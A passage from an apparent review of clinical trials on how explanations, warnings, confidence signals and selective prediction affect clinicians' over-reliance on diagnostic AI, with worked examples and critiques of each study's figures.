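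| Written rationale | A paragraph from an LLM arguing that the findings fit pneumonia | Whether those reasons produced the answer |

Local explanations are the most studied. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. In 37 of them, the explanation showed how much each part of the input influenced the output, usually with a heat map that colours the most influential areas of the image.

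### Three conditions that often fail

A flawed explanation can help a clinician notice a wrong answer only if it reflects how the model reached that answer. The clinician must also be able to judge the explanation with less effort than diagnosing the patient afresh.

A written rationale may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, used one AI model to diagnose skin conditions and an LLM to write the reasons afterwards. When the first model misclassified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, the LLM generated an explanation supporting that diagnosis, partly on the grounds that the mole's two halves did not match.

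Even an accurate explanation of a model's answer may not reveal that the answer is wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations, notes that the features that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may also contribute most to its incorrect ones. For example, a white patch on the lung may lead a model to identify pneumonia correctly in one patient and to mistake a tumour for pneumonia in another. A heat map highlighting the patch would look equally reasonable in both cases.

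An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and a clinician finds fault with the explanation for half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, she would fault the explanations for 50 wrong answers and 90 right ones. A bad reason should make her look again, but if she rejected all 140 answers, nearly two-thirds of the answers she rejected would be right.

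Clinicians may also misunderstand an explanation. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that they may mistake a correlation found by the model for a cause. They may not notice their misunderstanding, either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six types of AI output.

The effort of checking is a particular problem with written rationales. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with radiologists that used step-by-step rationales averaging 189 words, while the written case descriptions averaged only 55. Checking each claim against the scan would take much of the effort of reading the scan without AI.

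### Trials of heat maps and example images

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) is the best-known test of whether clinicians notice when an AI's explanation is faulty. In this vignette study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray.

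Each clinician also judged three vignettes with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heat map could have seen that the prediction was based on the wrong features.

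*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover from this loss.

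This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to expose errors, because the study compared clinicians' accuracy with their unaided performance and used explanations that did point to the flaw. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of explanation, because clinicians might have reacted differently to the sentence "This patient's age raised the score" than to a heat map highlighting a bone. Jabbour and colleagues later studied a different remedy, withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong.

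A 2024 study in the journal Radiology compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 2024). Some saw a local explanation, a box around the suspicious area. Others saw what the researchers called a global explanation, an image from an earlier case that resembled the patient's.

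| | Local explanation | Global explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% | +7.5 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 points |

Physicians accepted or rejected advice faster with boxes, and tended to trust it more quickly whether or not it was right. They may have saved time by checking the advice less. The 2.5-point loss could be due to chance, but the boxes did not help physicians catch errors.

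The boxes may still be the better design. If both differences are as large as measured, boxes give higher overall accuracy than example images whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. This is the reverse of the pattern with forcing steps. But every physician in the study saw one of the two explanations, so the study can't show whether either is better than the AI's answer alone.

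Most other studies of explanations have not tested whether explanations affect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports a benefit from explanations but used only correct advice. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which 33 explicitly measured trust, and explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33. Only six of the 51 explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that it had been set up to misclassify.

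The review also describes one study in live emergency care, in which 45 physicians received AI predictions with heat maps. They did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate. Explanations may fail to correct under-reliance as well as over-reliance in a busy department.

### Students given misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations in the trial with 111 pre-clinical students that Ong and colleagues describe (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises but argued for a particular wrong option. Solan (2026) gives the figures for each group of 37 students (*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*).

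| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that were the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students given misleading explanations chose the wrong option the explanations promoted in about 64% of their answers, compared with 20% among students without explanations. But their accuracy fell by only 12 percentage points, because most of those drawn to that option would have been wrong anyway. Only this drop meets the definition of over-reliance, although it amounts to more than half of the right answers students gave unaided.

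Oddly, correct explanations moved answers towards the right option by only two points, while misleading ones moved them towards the promoted option by 44. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to one option, or the students may have known too little to follow them. Unaided students scored about as well as they would have by guessing, assuming each question had five options.

The trial therefore does not show that correct explanations are useless to clinicians. It also can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice, because the students without explanations had no help from an LLM. Separating the two would require another group who saw the same wrong answers without explanations. The clearest lesson is that students with misleading explanations, unlike those with correct ones, were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong,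 so they could not rely on their confidence to judge when to ask someone.

### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

In the first experiment by Xu and colleagues, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence level, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an LLM's written explanation. Participants were about 70% accurate without the AI, and the table shows how much it changed their accuracy.

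| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With an LLM's text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, and the LLM's text had the largest effect. Compared with the answer alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It raised overall accuracy because the AI was right five times out of six, and would have lowered it with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. The explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The differences in overall accuracy between the explanations were small enough to be due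 to chance.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. The AI diagnosed about 79% of them correctly. Physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any type of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice.

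That conclusion is too strong, because there were few right answers that wrong advice could have changed. The physicians judged about 380 photographs with wrong advice. If they were right on 11.5% of those unaided, the advice could have changed only about 44 right answers to wrong ones in the whole experiment.

The physicians also made poor use of correct advice. The AI was right in 79% of cases, but the physicians' first choice was right in only about 33%, so they did not put the AI's correct diagnosis first in at least 46% of cases. They may have resisted wrong advice partly because they resisted advice in general. The LLM's text did not overcome this resistance. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the text and by 25.8 with the answer alone, though this difference could be due to chance.

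The text did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence track their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Physicians who are more confident when they are right can better judge when to seek a second opinion.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of a written explanation matters. They randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases without AI or with one of three types of output from GPT-4. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third set out step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

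| | Answer alone | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave the LLM's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last row depend on whether the explanation was right. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the LLM's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw only the answer.

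Part of the 12.2-point gain came from the LLM being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the LLM was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this excluded the cases where the formats differed most. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the LLM was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the answer alone. The reasoning may therefore help radiologists accept correct answers, but there is no good evidence that it helps them spot wrong ones.

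The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the LLM's diagnosis was right, they gave the same diagnosis 91% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94% of the time if it was not. Agreeing was perhaps right for those patients, but the similar rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that faulty reasoning makes clinicians suspicious.

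The high figures for the list of five diagnoses suggest that designs offering several possibilities may be risky. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses not on it. The comparison is imperfect because the LLM made different mistakes in each format, and radiologists might have made some of them anyway.

### Why experienced physicians seemed harder to mislead

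Expertise probably explains part of the difference between physicians and lay people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports Xu's view that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge. For someone with less experience, the explanation may become part of the evidence. A doctor who has seen many cases of Lyme disease can check the claim "this rash is typical of Lyme disease" against her memory of them, but a lay person has no such cases to remember.

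The two groups also did different tasks. Lay people chose between two answers and were usually right without help, so a persuasive wrong explanation could lower their accuracy a lot. Physicians had to name a condition themselves and usually failed, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Comparing the two groups therefore can't measure how much expertise protects against wrong advice.

A fairer comparison is between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This suggests that experience protects against deference, but the effect is modest and uncertain.

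The measure also doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. If the AI gave wrong advice on two cases, a physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still misdiagnose both cases 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential. Some of the students may have seemed more deferential only because they were worse at diagnosing skin conditions.

The trial by Teng and colleagues was harder for the students in another way, because every question came with an explanation designed to deceive them. Xu and colleagues used the mistakes that their AI actually made, on about a fifth of the cases. An LLM in a clinic would seldom mislead as consistently as the explanations in Teng's trial, but its errors could be just as persuasive.

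Physicians were also more deferential when they saw the AI's answer and the LLM's explanation before making their own first judgement. The share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they judged first. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, so this is a reason for caution with persuasive text but not proof that the text harmed decisions.

### Explanations that clinicians can check quickly

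An explanation is most likely to expose an error if it makes specific claims about things the clinician can see. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for recognised signs of melanoma and diagnoses the cancer if it finds at least two. It names each sign it finds and outlines the relevant part of the image. A dermatologist can therefore check the basis for the diagnosis by looking at each outlined area and deciding whether the sign is there.

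In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations of this kind than with the AI's predictions alone. Average accuracy does not show whether they caught more of the AI's errors. In the 2023 study, the explanations also increased dermatologists' trust and confidence, which would help only if the increase was larger when the AI was right.

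For an LLM, the equivalent would be an explanation that links each claim to its source. If the LLM writes that a patient's potassium is high and that a guideline recommends treatment at that level, the clinician could check both claims in seconds by clicking on the first to see the blood result and on the second to see the sentence in the guideline.

The study of 46 physicians described earlier suggests that citations alone may make over-reliance worse. None of the trials above compared an answer alone, an answer with an ordinary rationale, and an answer whose claims link to the exact evidence. A useful trial would make this comparison with both right and wrong advice, and record whether clinicians opened the links.

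An explanation can mislead by omitting relevant findings, even if every claim in it is correctly sourced. For the man with a torn aorta, an LLM could correctly cite his chest pain and a guideline on heart attacks without mentioning that his blood pressure differed between his arms. His physician could confirm every claim and still accept the wrong diagnosis. The explanation should therefore also list the findings that the diagnosis does not account for. The two studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues that found a safety benefit lend some support to this approach, because both deliberately made the AI's answer harder to accept, one of them by presenting opposing arguments.

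## Warnings, accuracy figures and confidence signals

Explanations take time to read, and clinicians often fail to notice when one is faulty. A quicker remedy is to show clinicians how far to trust the AI's answer, using a written warning, an accuracy figure or a coloured light. Warnings and accuracy figures are the same for every patient, so only a signal that changes from case to case can show which answers are wrong. In a 2026 trial, physicians reasoned better when they had such a signal alongside an accuracy figure. But half of the AI's advice in that trial was wrong, so it is unclear whether the signal would help with a tool that is usually right.

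### Three kinds of cue

| Cue | Example | What a clinician can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Some answers are wrong |
| Average accuracy | "This tool is right in 90% of cases" | How many answers are wrong |
| Case-specific signal | A red light beside this patient's result | Which answers are more likely to be wrong |

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans with an AI that is wrong on ten of them. A warning or an accuracy figure appears beside all 100 answers, so it doesn't show her which ones to check. But if a confidence light turns red for eight of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones, she can concentrate on those 17 scans, nearly half of which the AI got wrong.

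A fixed warning or accuracy figure can still affect a clinician's decisions. It may lead her to check every AI answer a little more carefully, which helps if she can recognise errors when she looks for them. An accuracy figure also lets her compare the AI with herself. If she is right about 70% of the time on a certain kind of scan and the AI is right 90% of the time, she should usually defer to it when she is unsure.

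### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a general warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three vignettes and chose between two diagnoses for each. The researchers had made the vignettes ambiguous by including features of both diagnoses. Students then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and they could change their answer. For a randomly chosen group, the feedback came with a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

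Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The confidence interval is wide (an odds ratio of 0.46 to 2.59), so the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the rate. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

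These students gave ChatGPT's advice little weight even without a warning. The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the usual 0.30, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already too low for a warning to reduce it much. The comparison with 0.30 is loose because a student with only two options either switches (a weight of 1) or does not (0), whereas someone estimating a number can move part of the way towards the advice.

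The result may therefore not carry over to clinicians who trust an AI too much. Participants in the eardrum study, for example, abandoned more than half of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, so a warning would have far more errors to prevent. The vignettes were also ambiguous, so the trial measured whether students took advice, not whether they took wrong advice.

A general warning did reduce over-reliance in an experiment that Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They asked 198 online participants to imagine that they were clinicians and to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. A majority of dark cells meant disease for some participants and health for others. An invented AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on all ten that had 60% dark cells.

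One group read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make errors, while the other read only that AI can help reduce human error. On the ten samples that the AI got wrong, participants who had read the warning gave the wrong answer about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other group. The two groups did about equally well on the other samples, so there was no sign that the warning led people to reject good advice.

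The benefit continued after the researchers switched the AI off. On new samples of the kind the AI had mislabelled, participants who had read the warning made errors about 14% of the time and the others about 28%. Some people had apparently learned the AI's mistake as if it were part of the rule, and fewer did so after a warning.

The warning probably worked because anyone who looked carefully could see that the AI was wrong. All the participants had practised the rule, and the evidence was on the screen. Real diagnoses are seldom so easy to check. In a further experiment, Vicente and Matute found that the warning had some benefit, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it.

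### Average accuracy figures

Another experiment by Vicente and Matute tested accuracy figures on 175 university students, using a similar task. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read no figure. The AI was actually wrong on ten of the 60 samples, or 17%.

| | "20% wrong" | "80% correct" | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on samples where the AI was wrong | 13% | 20% | 29% |
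| Errors on similar samples after the AI was switched off | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Students' average estimate of how often the AI was wrong | 27% | 35% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than the accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" did better on average than those who read the accuracy figure, but the difference was far from statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that they did better than students who read no figure, although that difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

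The last row of the table shows why knowing the AI's average error rate is not enough. Students who were not given an accuracy figure estimated that rate fairly well, and more closely than the other students did, yet they followed the AI's wrong answers most often.

An accuracy figure also doesn't ensure that people accept good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-assisted decisions more generally, in which researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answer, participants were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI performed at its usual level, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. Those who had been more confident at first were less likely to adopt a conflicting recommendation, so participants did weigh the advice against their own judgement, but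 many evidently did so badly.

A diagnostic tool's average accuracy may also hide large differences between patients. An AI that is right for 95% of common pneumonias and 50% of rare lung diseases could be right for about 90% of patients overall. Separate figures for each kind of case would be more useful, but a clinician has to know which kind she is dealing with before she can choose the right one.

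### A traffic light based on three LLMs

Qazi and colleagues combined an accuracy figure with a case-specific signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six vignettes with or without the two cues. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six.

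The trial's registry entry, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, sets out how the signal works:

1. ChatGPT generates a recommendation for the vignette in advance. For three vignettes, the researchers add an error.
2. Three LLMs each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, so one of them was the model that had produced the advice.
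3. The researchers average the three ratings and compare the result with ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions.
4. The light is red if the average is below that accuracy, orange if it is equal or higher but under 100%, and green only if it is 100%.
5. When the physician opens the panel with ChatGPT's recommendation, she sees its benchmark accuracy at the top and the light below.

This hypothetical example uses the man with a torn aorta and assumes that ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85%. The table shows how the light could depend on what the raters notice.

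| ChatGPT's recommendation | Three ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (wrong), and all three raters have doubts | 40%, 65%, 75% | 60% | Red |
| Heart attack (wrong), and one rater has doubts | 60%, 100%, 100% | 87% | Orange |
| Heart attack (wrong), and no rater has doubts | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| Torn aorta (right), with slight doubts | 90%, 95%, 100% | 95% | Orange |

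The average can hide an important disagreement between the models. In the second row, one model may have given a low rating because the man's blood pressure differs between his arms, but the physician sees the same colour as for the correct diagnosis in the last row. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal the disagreement but cause more false alarms. Green also requires perfect confidence from all three models, so many correct recommendations are likely to be orange.

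Physicians with the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to a copy of the registry entry on the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026), the most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one earned nine, while each correct supporting or opposing finding earned one. The score therefore depends heavily on the final diagnosis.

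In the group's earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. If the two trials were comparable, the cues would have recovered about half of that loss. The true benefit could be much smaller, since the interval starts at 1.4 points. The registry entry also listed an estimated enrolment of 50 physicians, but 72 took part. A larger sample is normally an advantage, but adding participants after looking at the data can make a chance result more likely.

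### Whether the traffic light would help in a clinic

The trial tested the two cues together, so the improvement may not have come from the traffic light. Seeing that ChatGPT fails some benchmark questions might have been enough to make physicians more careful, as the "20% wrong" message seems to have done for Vicente and Matute's students. Separating the effects would take four groups, given no cue, the accuracy figure alone, the light alone, or both.

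It is also unclear whether the benefit came from physicians resisting wrong advice. The registry entry lists this as the trial's main question, but the abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports only the score across all six vignettes. Very different changes in how physicians responded to right and wrong advice could produce the same 7.6-point benefit. The table applies the net-change formula to three possibilities.

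| Effect when the advice was wrong | Effect when it was right | Average in the trial (half right) | Average if 90% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| +15.2 points | None | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| +18.2 points | −3.0 points | +7.6 points | −0.9 points |

The first row would apply if an orange or green light encouraged physicians to accept good advice as much as a red light discouraged them from accepting bad advice. The last row would apply if the cues made physicians more suspicious of all advice. The trial's overall result fits all three rows, but only the first two would justify using the cues with a tool that is right 90% of the time.

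A red light would also be a less reliable sign of error in a clinic than in the trial, because the AI would be wrong less often. In the radiologist's example, the AI is wrong on one scan in ten, and the light turned red for eight of ten wrong answers and nine of 90 right ones. Only eight of those 17 red lights, or 47%, marked a wrong answer. If half of the AI's answers were wrong, as in the trial, the figure for the same light would be about 89%. Clinicians who often find nothing wrong after a red light may start to ignore it.

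The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the raters to detect. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendation, so GPT-5.1 was rating an answer that differed from the one it had produced. In a clinic, the model would be rating its own error, and whatever led it to misdiagnose the patient could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly. A fairer test would use mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

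Using models from different companies reduces this problem only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models gives full confidence to 20% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, all three will do so for 0.8% of wrong recommendations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if one wrong recommendation in ten reflects a mistake that all three share, such as overlooking the same rare disease, a green light will appear beside at least 10% of them, even though each model alone is no worse than before. The trial doesn't show how often this happens with naturally occurring errors.

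### Calibration of confidence scores

Many diagnostic tools produce their own confidence scores. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, 80% of the diagnoses to which a calibrated tool gives 80% confidence should be correct.

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. The table compares three hypothetical tools that each assess the same 200 patients and are right about 160 of them.

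| Tool | Confidence score | Patients | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 160 |
| B | 95% | 100 | 95 |
| B | 65% | 100 | 65 |
| C | 99% | 100 | 95 |
| C | 90% | 100 | 65 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every patient the same score, so the score is no more useful than an average accuracy figure. Tool B is calibrated and also separates the safer answers from the riskier ones. Tool C separates them equally well but is overconfident, because the diagnoses it scores at 90% are right only 65% of the time.

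Suppose that a physician working alone would correctly diagnose 75% of the patients in each group, and that she follows the AI whenever its confidence is above 75%. With tool B, she accepts the 100 answers scored at 95% and gets 95 right. She diagnoses the other 100 patients herself and gets 75 right, for a total of 170, or 85%. With tool A or C, she accepts every answer and gets 160 right, or 80%. Tool B's better confidence scores raise her accuracy by five percentage points, even though the AI's diagnoses are no more accurate.

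Of the 100 diagnoses that Tool B gives with 95% confidence, five are still wrong. The high score makes these errors harder to catch because it encourages the clinician to accept them. Calibration limits how often a tool is confidently wrong, but the clinician still can't tell from the scores which five diagnoses are wrong.

The problem is worse when an AI is confident because of findings that aren't in the image. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that answer questions about medical images, gives examples of a model describing such findings and basing a coherent but wrong answer on them. Asking the same model how sure it is may not expose the mistake. A tool's calibration may also fail at a hospital with different patients or scanners, so good calibration in the developer's tests is not enough.

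### How people use confidence scores

Low confidence scores seem to make people more cautious. In a study of decision support for breast cancer, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants agreed with the AI less and took slightly longer when its confidence was low. Lower agreement is an improvement only if the AI was wrong in those cases. High confidence came with a small fall in diagnostic performance. The paper suggests this was due to over-reliance on the AI, which was right about 80% of the time, but that explanation is uncertain because high confidence did not significantly increase agreement.

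Displaying an AI's uncertainty does not always stop medical experts from following its wrong answers. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells while seeing an AI's prediction and its uncertainty. Of the 30 responses where the AI was wrong, they agreed with it in 12. Some of the wrong predictions had high uncertainty, which should have warned the experts, but others looked safe because their uncertainty was low. With only five experts and no comparison without scores, the study can't show whether the scores reduced or increased over-reliance.

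A confident AI may also make its users more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. The effects are small, and the experiment was not specifically about clinicians. If clinicians respond similarly, an overconfident tool could discourage them from seeking a second opinion when they most need one.

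Showing an AI's uncertainty can also lead clinicians to check its output less. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines an AI had drawn around diseased areas on spine scans. When the software also displayed its uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The display can save time by directing physicians to the doubtful parts of an outline. But if the AI misses a diseased area and the display shows low uncertainty there, physicians could skip the place they most need to check.

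## Withholding AI advice that is likely to be wrong

Clinicians can still follow a doubtful answer when it comes with a confidence signal. Software could instead hide such answers, which computer scientists call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a preprint revised in 2026, tested this on 259 American clinicians. Hiding wrong predictions restored nearly all of the diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them, but less than half of the lost treatment accuracy. Clinicians also left patients untreated about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the true diagnoses, which a hospital's software doesn't have.

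### The rule and its threshold

For each patient, the software estimates the chance that its output is wrong. It shows the output if that chance is below a threshold and otherwise defers to the clinician. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer. If a tool gives each disease a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the rule hides scores in the middle, such as 0.55, and shows those near either end, such as 0.03 or 0.96.

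Coverage is the share of cases in which the AI shows its output. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, so clinicians see fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 predictions and correctly estimates the chance that each is wrong: 2% for 6,000 of them, 10% for 2,000, 30% for 1,200 and 60% for 800. Suppose also that, compared with working alone, clinicians are 5 percentage points more accurate when they see a correct prediction and 12 points less accurate when they see a wrong one. Jabbour's team measured effects close to these.

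| Output shown if the chance of error is | Coverage | Wrong predictions shown | Decisions improved by right advice | Decisions spoiled by wrong advice | Net gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100% | 1,160 | 442 | 139 | 303 |
| Under 50% | 92% | 680 | 426 | 82 | 344 |
| Under 20% | 80% | 320 | 384 | 38 | 346 |
| Under 5% | 60% | 120 | 294 | 14 | 280 |

The strictest threshold hides 1,040 wrong predictions but also 2,960 right ones, so clinicians do worse than if they had seen every prediction. With these effects, hiding a prediction helps only if its chance of error is above 5 / (5 + 12), or about 29%. Even the best threshold in the table adds only 43 right decisions in 10,000, because most of the AI's advice was worth showing.

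The rule also works only if the AI's uncertainty varies between patients. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021) describes a model that used health records to predict whether patients had other serious illnesses. Its measured uncertainty was zero for 86% of patients, so a threshold could defer at most the other 14%. Deferring all of them raised the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.70 to 0.73 on the rest.

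### Learning when the clinician is likely to do better

A rule that withholds AI advice whenever the AI's chance of error exceeds a threshold ignores how accurate the clinician would be without it. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of being right about each of two skin conditions. The dermatologist on duty recognises the first 95% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The rule treats the two alike, although withholding the advice helps with the first and hurts with the second.

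Learned deferral takes the clinician's likely performance into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle each case. The training data must include decisions that experts made themselves. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, argue that the classifier should also learn to make up for the human's weaknesses instead of minimising its average error. A dermatologist who often misses rare rashes might get more help from a mediocre model that is good at recognising them than from a model that is better overall but misses them too.

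For antibiotic prescribing, *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) treats "defer" as one more option beside the drugs. In training, deferring earns the reward

r(defer) = r(a) + λ

where a is the drug the doctor actually prescribed and λ is a bonus for deferring. If the doctor's choice is worth 0.80 and the model's best choice 0.85, the better action is to defer whenever λ is above 0.05. The hospital can therefore set how readily the software hands cases back.

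Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to defer to a clinician. On a large set of stored, de-identified British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25%. But Google DeepMind calls the settings hypothetical, and in most work on learned deferral the AI decides the cases it doesn't defer. If a clinician instead receives the AI's advice on those cases, she can still reject it, which may reduce the benefit.

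Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, keep the AI in an advisory role and use a second model to select which of its predictions to suppress. They tested this on hospital data on deaths, intensive care admissions and readmissions, with simulated clinicians. When the AI predicted better than the clinicians, suppression improved the combined performance of clinicians and AI without making it less fair to particular patient groups. When the clinicians predicted better, letting them work without AI was often as fair or fairer. Hospitals that use suppression therefore still need to ask whether their clinicians need the AI at all.

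### An early proposal for knee scans

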